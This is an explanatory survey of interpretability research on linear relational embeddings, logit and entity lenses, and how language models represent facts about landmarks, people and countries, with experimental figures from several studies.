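Their proposal starts from networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible vectors into many regions and computes a linear function in each. If a vector goes through the remaining layers without receiving anything from other positions, its region determines which token gets the highest score. They define that token as the vector's meaning. To find it, they remove all attention to other positions from the remaining layers and run the vector through them.

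The developers demonstrate this on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with the prompt "The capital of France is". In layers 20 to 25, the top token is "Paris" without a leading space, which is the right city but the wrong token for that place in a sentence. The version with the space becomes the top token in the final layers. Neither the logit lens nor Patchscopes showed this switch. The developers say that the switch does not occur for every model and prompt, and that they can't confirm a ground truth without already knowing it.

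The definition gives a unique answer for a given model, but a unique answer isn't necessarily the right one. The logit lens also gives a unique answer using only the model, and the developers reject it because of drift. The theory also relies on simplifications. It leaves out normalisation, and most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their regions are only approximately linear.

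The method has two further problems with subject representations. It still runs the remaining MLPs, so an early vector that holds only a name can acquire facts before it is decoded, as it can in Patchscopes. It also removes attention to other positions, so it may well give "is" as the true meaning of the vector at the end of "Space Needle", even if an attention head could have used the same vector to answer "Seattle".

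## Landmarks and the countries they stand in

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses take only a vector as input, not a question. When one of them decodes the vector for the Space Needle, words about towers and tourism can displace the country's name from the top tokens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, addressed this by building a separate map for each kind of fact. One map predicts a landmark's country from its vector, and another predicts its continent. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues studied the same facts with a lens that contains no information about the question.

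### One map for one kind of fact

A relation is a kind of fact that links many subjects to their answers, such as "landmark in country". Take a prompt like "The Space Needle is in the country of". Let s be the subject representation after some layer, and let o be the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, which the unembedding matrix turns into the answer. Everything the model does in between is a function of s and the surrounding text c:

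o = F(s, c)

This function is far from linear overall, but near one particular subject s₀ a first-order approximation may be good enough:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for each of eight subjects of a relation, using a prompt that contained the other seven as worked examples, and averaged the results. They call the averaged map a linear relational embedding, or LRE. For a new landmark, a researcher applies the LRE to the landmark's vector and decodes the output with the unembedding matrix.

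The LRE avoids the dilution that affects the general Jacobian lens because it uses only prompts that ask for a country and only the position where the answer is due. Its drawback is that someone has to choose the question in advance.

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE's top token is also the model's top token. An LRE that reproduces all the model's answers, including its mistakes, is therefore perfectly faithful. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model gets right, so a faithful answer in their study is also a correct one, but in the 2026 study it may be wrong.

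The averaged W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. When the researchers compared pairs of real subjects in GPT-J, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted, for the four relations where they report the ratio. They link this to layer normalisation, which does not pass on changes of scale, and correct for it by multiplying W by a constant, β.

Suppose most of the eight reference landmarks are French, so that the average output scores France at 3 and Italy at 2. The Colosseum's vector differs from theirs, and W turns the difference into 0.6 more for Italy and 0.2 less for France. France still scores higher, by 2.8 to 2.6. Multiplying the difference by 2.25 puts Italy ahead, by 3.35 to 2.55. Rohweder and colleagues apply β in this way, while Hernandez and colleagues use a slightly different method, multiplying Ws by β and leaving b unchanged.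 In GPT-J, average faithfulness across the relations was 17 per cent at β = 0, where every subject gets the same answer, 43 per cent at β = 1 and 59 per cent at the chosen value of 2.25.

### The logit lens as a special case

If W is the identity matrix and b is zero, the LRE becomes the logit lens. Hernandez and colleagues used this as a baseline, and the full LRE matched the model's output more often in all four of their relation categories (facts, common sense, language and social bias). It also beat a version that only adds a constant vector, a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples, and an LRE applied to the name's embedding before any layer had processed it. The last comparison fits the idea of enrichment, since the early layers evidently add something the map depends on.

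The comparison with the logit lens is rather uneven. The LRE uses the question and eight examples, while the logit lens uses neither and is counted correct only if the answer ranks above every other word connected with the subject.

Faithfulness varied widely between relations. In GPT-J, it was above 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations. It reached 88 per cent for countries' capitals, but no linear method got above 6 per cent for companies' chief executives, even though the model could name dozens of them. For landmarks, faithfulness was 36 per cent for the country and 56 per cent for the continent.

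Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model decodes facts like the chief executives non-linearly. But eight examples may be too few to find the right map. Ravfogel and colleagues make this point about a related result. The 2023 study had reported that subject vectors don't linearly encode the unembedding rows of their answers, but Ravfogel and colleagues, using more data per relation and a different training objective, found that they do. So a low faithfulness score is stronger evidence against this particular LRE than against every linear map.

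The country map worked best at layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers. At layer 13 of the same model, the logit lens still returned "Jr" and "Archives" for the hockey player Mark Messier. W, like the matrix of the Jacobian lens, can add information that only the later layers supply, so a landmark's vector at layer 6 may not contain the country yet, even in a form the logit lens can't decode. The vector only has to identify the landmark well enough for W to map it to the country.

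### Moving the Space Needle to Italy

A faithful map might pick up on something that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Hernandez and colleagues ran each LRE backwards. To make the model place the Space Needle in Italy, the procedure is:

1. Run the country prompt for the Space Needle and for the Colosseum, and keep the two final vectors, o and o′.
2. Calculate the change in the subject's vector that should turn one into the other, Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).
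3. Add Δs to the Space Needle's vector at the chosen layer and let the model run on.
4. Count the edit as a success if the model's top prediction is now "Italy".

The map's causality is the share of edits that succeed. In practice, W⁻¹ has to be an approximation that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because a full inverse would magnify the noise in the weakest ones. For the landmark-country map, the researchers kept 97 of 4,096 directions.

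The edits succeeded for 68 per cent of landmarks with the country map and 91 per cent with the continent map, in both cases well above the map's faithfulness. Nearly every relation showed the same pattern. Edits can succeed more often than the map is faithful because errors in the constant b cancel out when one output is subtracted from another, and because the model's own layers do the decoding after the edit.

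This is much stronger evidence than a word in a top-k list, since it shows that the model's answer depends on the directions that the map picks out. Those directions may encode more than the country, though. Δs approximates the whole difference between the Colosseum and the Space Needle, and the published test checks only the country, so the edit may also have changed the landmark's city, language and history.

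### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also used the LRE to build the attribute lens, which applies one relation's map to any vector in the model and decodes the result. They demonstrate it on the text "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley played professional basketball, studied at Princeton and later became a senator. At his name, the sport and university lenses both produce high-scoring answers, while the logit lens produces guesses about the next word.

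A more demanding test used prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. Some prompts gave a false statement such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and left the model to complete it a third time. Others gave the false statement once, followed by an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts the model normally gets right. The researchers applied the attribute lens to the last mention of the subject.

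| Prompt | Source of the ranking | Correct answer ranks first | Correct answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | Model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Falsehood repeated | Attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

The vector for "England" apparently still supports "London" after the text has twice given the capital as Oslo. The correct answer was also among the model's top two predictions for a third of the repeated falsehoods.

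These figures cover only facts that the model has learned. For a landmark that wasn't in the training data, the country lens will still usually rank a country first, because b shifts its output toward countries. The experiment includes no unknown subjects, so it can't show how often a confident "France" from the attribute lens is only a default.

It is also unclear how specific each map is to its relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each of 79 relations to the subjects of all the others. Many maps worked on relations they did not come from. The relations fell into blocks, one of which contained both "landmark in country" and "primary language spoken in a country". Maps from blocks with nothing in common scored zero on each other's subjects.

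Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract a general property, such as the country that goes with a subject, rather than a particular relation. If so, the country lens might return "France" for the Statue of Liberty, which came from France but stands in the United States. That answer would reflect a real association but give the wrong location. "Jakarta" in Sukarno's list has the same problem, but here the attribute lens has at least limited the candidates to countries.

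### A lens for what a subject is known for

An LRE works for capitals but not for fathers. Rohweder and colleagues propose that this difference depends mainly on the subject's vector, rather than on some relations being more linear than others. A linear map should easily find an answer that the vector already promotes strongly before any question is asked.

To test this they needed a reading that uses no information about the relation, so they invented the entity lens. It is a Jacobian lens with a much narrower average. Instead of general text, it uses eight reference entities of the same type as the subject, such as eight other landmarks, each in the prompt "{} is known for". J_i is the Jacobian from reference i's vector to the final vector at the end of that prompt. The lens has two forms, where s_e is the vector for the subject:

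noncontrastive: average of J_i s_e

contrastive: average of J_i (s_e − s_i)

The noncontrastive lens returns words the model tends to produce about the subject. The contrastive lens subtracts what the subject shares with the references. For Russia, the noncontrastive lens might return "Europe", which is equally true of Spain and Italy, while the contrastive lens was meant to bring out words like "vodka" and "Kremlin". Neither lens includes the constant b, so β would only multiply the whole output by a constant. It can be left out because this doesn't change the order of the tokens after normalisation.

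The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, and the 28 relations from the 2023 dataset whose subjects are named entities. For each subject, the researchers looked up the rank of the model's own answer to the relation's question in the entity lens's output at layer 17. A relation's score is the negative of the median base-10 logarithm of these ranks, so higher scores are better. A score of −1 means a median rank of 10, and −2 means 100.

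Across the 28 relations, the contrastive lens's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers, and is 1 if the orders match exactly. The noncontrastive lens's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.765.

The lens uses no information about the relation, but the score does, because someone has to ask the model the question first to find out which token to look for. A researcher with only the lens's list for the Space Needle can't tell whether the country will be easy to decode.

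### Rank 49 and rank 270

The two landmark relations show both where this explanation works and where it runs into trouble.

| | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in the dataset | 836 | 947 |
| Different answers | 91 | 5 |
| LRE faithfulness, GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| LRE faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B (Rohweder and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Entity-lens score, OLMo-3-7B | −1.69 | −2.43 |
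| Median rank of the model's answer | about 49 | about 270 |

OLMo's higher faithfulness may reflect how the layer and β were chosen, rather than a more linear representation of landmarks than GPT-J's. Rohweder and colleagues chose the best of 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation, using the same subjects they then scored. The 2023 study used one β for the whole model and picked the layer that gave the best edits.

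The median rank of 49 is useful for judging top-k lists. It means that a list of 50 tokens from this lens would include the country that the model names for only about half of the landmarks. If known countries are missing half the time, then by the earlier calculation, not finding the country raises the probability that the model doesn't know it from 50 to 66 per cent. That is some evidence, but not much. (It also treats every answer the model gives as knowledge, which is generous.)

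Rohweder and colleagues attribute the lens's rankings to salience, meaning how readily the subject prompts the model to produce the answer. To measure salience, they had the model generate 90 tokens for each subject after each of two prompts, "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First,". They then checked whether either text mentioned the correct answer. The country was mentioned for 56 per cent of landmarks and was in the lens's top five for 30 per cent.

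When the model wrote about a city, it mentioned the country 96 per cent of the time, and the country was in the lens's top five for 71 per cent of cities. For people's mothers, the figures were 10 and 1 per cent. Across the 14 relations where both were measured, the correlation between them was 0.57. This supports the salience account, but the check is not very independent because one of the writing prompts is almost the same as the lens's own. Some exceptions are also large. For example, capitals came up in the model's writing only 29 per cent of the time but were in the lens's top five for 42 per cent of countries.

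The continent's LRE is more faithful than the country's, although on this account the continent should be harder to decode because the lens ranks it far lower. A straight line fitted to all 28 relations predicts a faithfulness of about 68 per cent for the continent, but the actual figure is 92 per cent.

The researchers attribute this to the small number of possible answers, only five. The LRE can choose the right continent even if the landmark's vector hardly promotes it, as long as something else rules out the words that aren't continents. The reverse happens with people's fathers, where nearly every subject has a different answer and faithfulness is only 7 per cent, 38 points below the prediction. Across the relations, faithfulness tended to be higher relative to the prediction when more subjects shared each answer, with a correlation of 0.60.

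One of the five answers, Antarctica, also dominates the data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) leaves the continent relation out of its analysis because 74 per cent of the answers are Antarctica. If the model's own answers follow roughly the same distribution, a map that returned "Antarctica" for every landmark would have a faithfulness of about 74 per cent. The LRE's 92 per cent would be only about 18 points better, which is much less impressive than the score alone suggests.

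*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also warns, in general terms, that faithfulness can be too high when the model and the map both keep returning a relation's default token. Guessing the most common answer is a strong strategy for many relations. Christ and colleagues found that it was right 30 per cent of the time on average across their 79 relations, while compressed versions of their maps were right 42 per cent of the time on new subjects.

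The Antarctic landmarks complicate the comparison of ranks too. Antarctica isn't a country, so about 700 of the 947 landmarks in the continent relation presumably have no counterpart in the country relation. The medians of 49 and 270 therefore describe largely different places, and many of the Antarctic ones are likely obscure glaciers and ridges. Comparing the two ranks for the same landmark, such as the Colosseum's ranks for "Italy" and "Europe", would be more informative.

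### Where the word "continent" comes from

The constant b, which Rohweder and colleagues call the anchor, probably pushes the LRE towards continents when the landmark's vector doesn't. It comes from the outputs for the eight reference subjects, and those outputs are all answers to the same question.

To test this, the researchers took LREs apart and recombined them. They used two relations with the same subjects, the capitals and largest cities of 22 countries where these differ, such as Australia and Brazil. The model answered all 44 questions correctly. The intact capital LRE gave the right capital for 12 of the 22 countries. When the researchers kept its anchor but replaced its Ws with the Ws from the largest-city LRE, it still gave 12 capitals. The anchor alone gave none. So in this experiment, the anchor determined whether the output was a capital or a largest city, and Ws contributed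 the country.

They then used the noncontrastive entity lens as the subject's contribution. This produced 7 capitals with the capital anchor and 4 largest cities with the largest-city anchor, while the real LRE produced 12 in each case. It did much better on athletes, giving the right sport for 21 out of 24, though the anchor alone already got 6 of those. The real LRE got 22.

The prompt "{} is known for" doesn't seem essential. The subject's contribution from a prompt about the country's currency yielded 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, about the same as with the entity lens. The errors are also familiar. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, the capital LRE returned Paris, which is connected with both countries but is the capital of neither.

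Chughtai and colleagues found a similar division of labour in attention heads, where some heads raise all countries at once and others promote the subject's attributes. In the continent relation, the anchor can raise the five continents above all other tokens, so the landmark's vector only has to separate them. The entity lens has no anchor, so the continent has to outrank tens of thousands of other tokens without that help. This explanation extrapolates from countries and athletes, since Rohweder and colleagues did not run this experiment on landmarks.

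### How the references change the list

With the contrastive lens, the list for a subject also depends on the reference landmarks it is compared with. Suppose the Louvre's vector contains a "France" component of size 3. If none of the reference landmarks are French, the component stays at 3 after the subtraction. If half of them are French and have the same component, 1.5 remains. If all of them are French and have the same component, it falls to 0, and "France" drops down the list even though the Louvre's vector hasn't changed.

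Rohweder and colleagues demonstrated this with people's native languages. They used the same 61 French speakers each time and changed only the eight references:

| Reference people | Median rank of "French", contrastive | Median rank of "French", noncontrastive |
|---|---|---|
| None French | 47 | 64 |
| Four French, four not | 115 | 82 |
| All French | 665 | 55 |

With French references, the contrastive lens's top 50 tokens would usually omit the language that most of these people's vectors plainly support. The noncontrastive lens uses the same Jacobians in each row and is hardly affected, so the subtraction must cause the fall.

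No choice of references is neutral enough to avoid this, because references that are neutral for one question may be badly skewed for another. For 23 people who weren't French speakers, the model's answer had a median rank of about 6 with the all-French set, which was the best, and about 93 with the all-non-French set, which was the worst. Rohweder and colleagues therefore prefer the noncontrastive form.

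This matters for the landmark figures because the published score for each relation seems to come from the contrastive lens. The correlation calculated from those scores is 0.74, which matches the contrastive result and not the noncontrastive 0.765. If the references for the continent relation came from its own subjects, about six of the eight would be Antarctic on average. The lens would then be subtracting Antarctica from landmarks that are mostly in Antarctica. In the French experiment, going from no French references to four multiplied the rank by 2.4, and going to eight multiplied it by 14. The continent's rank is 5.5 times the country's, well within that range.

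So the continent's low rank may have little to do with salience. Subtraction should affect the country relation much less, because its answers are spread over 91 countries and eight random references would seldom share the subject's country. The noncontrastive scores for the two landmark relations would show how much of the gap is due to subtraction, but the paper doesn't list them.

### Seven models

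Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models and included three simpler ways of reading the same subjects: the plain logit lens, a differential version that first subtracts the average vector of the references, and the attributes rate. Both logit lens scores are again based on the rank of the model's answer. Each number is a correlation with LRE faithfulness across the relations.

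| Model | Entity lens, contrastive | Entity lens, noncontrastive | Logit lens | Differential logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
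| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The entity lens is more consistent across models than the logit lens, but it isn't always better. The logit lens has the highest correlation in GPT-J and in Qwen3 8B, where its 0.79 is the highest in the table, and the two are practically tied in Mistral. In Pythia, the logit lens is useless. The two forms of the entity lens perform about equally well, and the confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero in every model.

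These correlations concern the order of the relations, not how close the answers are to the top. If the logit lens put countries at rank 5,000 and fathers at rank 20,000, the correlation could still be very high, even though neither answer would appear in a printed list.

The attributes rate does very badly, since relations with a higher rate tend to have less faithful LREs in OLMo and Gemma. This doesn't mean that a high rate is a sign of ignorance, because the rate doesn't measure whether the top tokens include the answer to a particular question. "Country capital" and "country currency" have mostly the same kind of subject, so their rates should be similar, but the faithfulness of their LREs in OLMo is 88 and 40 per cent. A person's top tokens can score well because they include many relevant biographical words, even if their father's name is missing. The other columns have a big advantage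 here because they all measure the rank of the answer itself.

The attributes rate is therefore not a guide to which facts an LRE will recover. It may still reflect how much the vector contains about the subject in general, but this comparison doesn't test that.

### A newline and other details

The 0.66 for the contrastive lens in Qwen3 8B took some adjustment. With the original prompt, "{} is known for", the correlation was only 0.34. Because this was so low, the researchers tried other prompts, with everything else unchanged:

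| Prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|
| {} is | 0.24 |
| {} | 0.25 |
| {} is known for | 0.34 |
| {} can be described as | 0.43 |
| a newline, then {} is known for | 0.66 |
| Facts about {}: | 0.67 |
| Information about {}: | 0.70 |
| Entity: {} is known for | 0.73 |

The prompts in the top half begin with the subject, and those in the bottom half have something before it. In this model, vectors at the first position of a text are abnormally large, which would affect any subject whose name is a single token, such as "France". Adding one newline moves the subject to the second position and nearly doubles the correlation. The wording of the prompt makes little difference once the subject is out of the first position.

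Four of the seven models in the comparison use the newline, including both Qwen models. The fix has a clear technical reason, but the researchers looked for it because the first result was disappointing. They would not have done the same search if a bad prompt had happened to give a high correlation. Because of the same technical problem, anyone who decodes a name with no text in front of it, which is the natural way to keep context out of the vector, should check the size of the vector first.

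The evidence is mixed on whether the wording of the LRE's own prompts matters. Hernandez and colleagues found that four ways of asking for a country's capital gave almost the same faithfulness, 84 to 87 per cent. But according to Rohweder and colleagues, *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which trains its linear maps to match the model's output probabilities, found that linearity varies with the phrasing of the relation, as well as with the model and layer.

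### What 28 relations can establish

A correlation of 0.7355 across 28 relations is very unlikely to be chance. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.87, but this treats the relations as independent, which they aren't, because several share subjects. The result also depends on how one scores a few awkward cases. Two relations about presidents and years initially had perfect faithfulness scores because of how the model splits numbers into tokens. Without correcting for this, the correlation would have been 0.416.

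Rohweder and colleagues checked several other explanations for the correlation. Controlling for the number of subjects per answer and for how common the answer token is raised it slightly, to 0.784. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as all the people or all the landmarks, kept it between 0.70 and 0.80. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on one type of subject or simply reflect how common the answer words are.

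Training data is a serious alternative explanation for the link between salience and faithfulness. In OLMo, faithfulness correlates at 0.57 with the number of training documents that mention the answer, and at 0.46 with the number that mention the subject and answer together. In an earlier OLMo model, Merullo and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.82, between causality and how often subjects and answers occurred together. Edits consistently worked for relations whose pairs averaged more than about 1,000 co-occurrences. If the training text often mentions the Eiffel Tower and France together, that could both make France salient and make the country map faithful. The entity lens would then predict faithfulness without salience being the cause. The published controls account for how likely the answer token is in general, but not for these document counts.

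Both measurements multiply the subject's vector by an average Jacobian taken from the subject's position to the end of a short prompt. It is not too surprising, then, that they agree about which answers are easy to find, and some of that agreement may come from shared errors. The logit lens's good performance on Qwen3 8B helps with this concern, because the logit lens uses no Jacobian.

Showing that salience causes faithfulness would take an intervention, such as strengthening or weakening the "Italy" component in the vectors of Italian landmarks and checking whether the entity lens's rank and the LRE's success change together. Rohweder and colleagues describe their result as correlational. Their recombination experiment shows what the parts of an LRE contribute, but not why some relations have better LREs than others.

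The correlation across relations also need not hold for individual landmarks. Even if countries are generally easier to decode than chief executives, the lens's ranking of "Italy" for the Colosseum may be a poor predictor of whether the country map will work for it. When Rohweder and colleagues compared the two rankings fact by fact within each relation, the median correlation was 0.235, with a range of −0.40 to 0.66. They attribute this partly to names that the model confuses with someone else's and to answers whose first token carries little meaning.

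## Wrong namesakes, word pieces and other languages

The 2023 relation dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the entity lens's top token for him is "whistlebl". Rohweder and colleagues trace this token to a different Thommessen, the law firm Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, which is known for its work on digital whistleblowing.

They call this problem reference competition. For another actor, Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which they connect with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the strongest associations are "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing". The dataset asks for the star's constellation, which the name already gives in abbreviated form. Cnc is the astronomers' abbreviation for Cancer, but CNC also stands for computerised numerical control, which runs machine tools.

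The explanation is more convincing for the star than for the two actors. Sobel is a fairly common Jewish surname, so the same three words could appear without the model confusing Barry with a specific person. "Whistlebl" is much more specific, but the researchers found the law firm after seeing the token. One could test this directly by pairing "Thommessen" with several other first names and checking whether "whistlebl" stays on top.

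Rohweder and colleagues also use namesakes to explain the three relations where the lens's ranking of individual facts agreed worst with the LRE's. The correlations were −0.40 for universities, −0.39 for occupations and −0.04 for instruments. But random confusion should only push a correlation towards zero, so the two well below zero probably have another cause as well.

### Why the end of a name can dominate

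The vector at the last token of "Rolf Thommessen" represents the surname, or its last piece, from the start, but it gets information about "Rolf" only through attention. If the training text mostly used the surname for a law firm, a weak signal from the first name may not change what the MLPs add to the vector.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this signal in ordinary words. They artificially split words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B, then compared the vector at the last piece with the intact word's vector near the end of the model. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or", although the last piece is the same.

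They then copied the attention output at the last piece from successful splits into failed ones. Doing this in the model's second layer closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than in any other layer. The outputs of the three main heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the whole word's embedding, so the signal is small, and the MLP has to combine it with the last piece.

When this fails, the model seems to treat the last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance" and "d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". After "ad" and "vanced", they include "technology". "Cnc" may fail similarly, but the experiment can't confirm it, because names that are always split into several tokens have no single-token version to compare with.

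Joining the pieces also takes time. Across twelve models, it took 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding, which GPT-J uses, and 5 to 10 in those with learned absolute positions, which GPT-2 uses. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word before the whole word. A list from a very early layer may therefore describe only part of a name. (This doesn't explain the lack of hockey words for Mark Messier at layer 25 of GPT-2, which is far too late.)

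### What remains of the name in its last vector

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested whether the vector at "Wars" still records that the name was "Star Wars". For each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, they trained linear probes, which are matrices that predict a token from a vector. Each probe predicted either the current token or one of the three before it.

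At the last token of a subject's name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, which didn't happen at other tokens. The Llama 2 test used 5,063 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. Multi-token words in Wikipedia showed the same pattern. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and suggest that the model is replacing the pieces of the name with a representation of the whole.

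They also tried to use erasure to find the names and words that a model treats as units. Their score is high when information about a sequence's own tokens fades between layers 1 and 9, and lower when information about tokens outside the sequence fades too. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9 per cent of them were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama 3, the share was only 5 per cent. The method found fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the text, so a low score is little evidence that the model failed to assemble a name.

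A vector can lose the tokens and still identify the subject. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by making models write out the full name. They call their tool an entity lens too, but it is a different method, and "multi-token mention decoder" describes it better. It works like this:

1. Run a news sentence through the model and keep the vector at the last token of a name.
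2. Feed this vector back in at the model's input, with a second vector that training has fitted to act as an instruction to write the name. There is one such instruction vector per layer, and the model itself stays unchanged.
3. Let the model generate text, and count only an exact copy of the name as correct.

The best models reproduced about 65 per cent of the names, most of which were two or more tokens long. As a control, the researchers trained new instruction vectors for random three-token sequences, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9 per cent of them. When the model could also copy from the original sentence, the figures were 93 per cent for names and 19 per cent for random sequences. The last vector of a familiar name evidently contains something that the last vector of a random sequence lacks.

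The errors are more useful for judging a top-k list. These are some of Phi-2's:

| Name in the text | Name the model wrote | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber | Surname |
| M. Waugh | J. Waugh | Surname |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | Italian football |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie | Norwegian skiing |
| Rangoon | Yangon | The city, under its newer name |

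The Huber and Waugh errors, like the Sobel one, involve a different person with the same surname. The Mancini error would be much harder to notice in a top-k list, because "Italy", "football" and "coach" would look right for Mancini even if the vector were closer to Mazzone's.

How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than its number of tokens, so wrong namesakes are probably most common for obscure people. Averaging all of a name's vectors instead of using only the last one made names easier to reproduce. At the input layer, accuracy rose from 33 to 51 per cent, although the pieces could come back in the wrong order ("YALIT" for "ITALY"). But averaging made it harder to find a landmark's country with a linear map. The last token is apparently a better place to look for facts, even though the name is harder to recover from it.

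### A wrong subject or a missing fact

Suppose that "actor" is missing from Thommessen's list. The model may have the wrong Thommessen, or have the right one and not know his job, or know it without the lens ranking it highly. A few checks can help to separate these cases:

- **Change the first name.** If "Thommessen" gives nearly the same list alone, with "Rolf" and with "Anna", the first name contributes little.
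- **Decode the name.** If a mention decoder returns "Peter Huber" for Guenther Huber, the subject is wrong, whatever the list looks like.
- **Ask the model.** If it describes a law firm when asked who Rolf Thommessen is, it has probably misidentified him. If it describes an actor, it has the fact, and the list is misleading.
- **Add context.** A few words about the intended person should change the list if the problem is a namesake.

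Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, provide evidence that context can help a model distinguish entities that share a name. They gave models sentences with ambiguous names and repeated each sentence, so that when a model processed the second mention of a name, it could use the words that followed the first. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. Across all the ambiguous names, a score for how well the vectors group by entity rose from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

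The researchers first reduced each vector to 20 dimensions, choosing the ones that best separated the labelled entities. The result therefore shows that the vectors contain enough information to tell namesakes apart, but a logit lens might still not rank the right words highly.

Context can also reveal the answer. Adding "the film star" is useless for testing whether the model knows Thommessen's occupation, but it would be acceptable for testing his nationality. If the list then contains film-related tokens but still lacks his country, a wrong namesake is a much less likely explanation for the missing country. Rohweder and colleagues recommend that future datasets check which entity a model associates with each name and count misidentified subjects separately from decoding errors, but they have not tested a way to do this.

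### "University" as a correct answer

Even with the right subject, a score can mislead because it usually covers only the first token of the answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, OLMo's answer begins with "University". The usual scoring counts this as correct for anyone whose university's name starts with that word, whether the model would have continued with "of Chicago" or "of Oslo".

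A map that returned "University" for all 91 people would match the model's output 59 per cent of the time. The real LRE's faithfulness for this relation is also 59 per cent. The two figures may be equal by coincidence, but the score is not evidence that the LRE extracts anything about where a person studied.

The token "University" may also make the entity lens look worse than it is. Hardly anyone is known for the word "University", and the median rank of the model's answer is about 24,000. "Chicago" could be near the top of a person's list without improving the score. This may also help explain the correlation of −0.40. When the answer is "University", the LRE can easily rank it first while the lens ranks it very low, and the reverse may be true for an answer like "Harvard".

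For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues calculated the share of distinct answers that have the same first token as another answer. The share was above 25 per cent in 6 of the 47 relations, including mothers (61 per cent), fathers (58 per cent) and universities (45 per cent). For parents, the shared token is presumably often a common first name, so "Mary" would be correct for many different mothers.

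The experiment on capitals and largest cities had smaller scoring errors. The expected first token for India's capital was "New", so "Delhi" counted as wrong. "Sao" didn't match "São" for Brazil's largest city. The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, whose first token is "N", so a lone "N" counted as right. Scoring the whole answer would fix all three.

A more serious error came from a token with no content. OLMo's tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it, but never to a digit, so it splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". The model's first token was therefore a space in the relations for presidents' birth years and election years. The LRE also returned a space, so both relations had a faithfulness of 1.000.

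The researchers fixed this by putting the space at the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to contain digits. Faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. Even these scores are too high, because "174" fits any year from 1740 to 1749.

The bare space would have cut the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. Two of the 28 relations could change it this much because they would have tied for first in faithfulness, while the lens ranked their answers very low. Even after the correction, the median rank for birth years was about 28,000. Printing a few answer tokens is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

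### Subjects at the start of the prompt

A subject's position can also spoil its list of top tokens, which is why Qwen3 8B needed the extra newline. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why vectors at the first position grow so large.

The first token can attend only to itself, while attention at later tokens mixes vectors from several positions. Early MLPs respond to this difference by adding a very large vector at the first position. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector points in almost the same direction for every input after two layers. Peng and colleagues describe it as semantically vacuous. Attention heads in later layers can attend to the first position when they have nothing useful to retrieve.

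In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). If the part specific to the subject still has a length of 500 and the rest points in a direction shared by all first tokens, the subject's part is only about a seventh of the vector's length after normalisation. The shared direction raises the same tokens for every subject, so the top-token lists for "France" and "Japan" could look almost identical.

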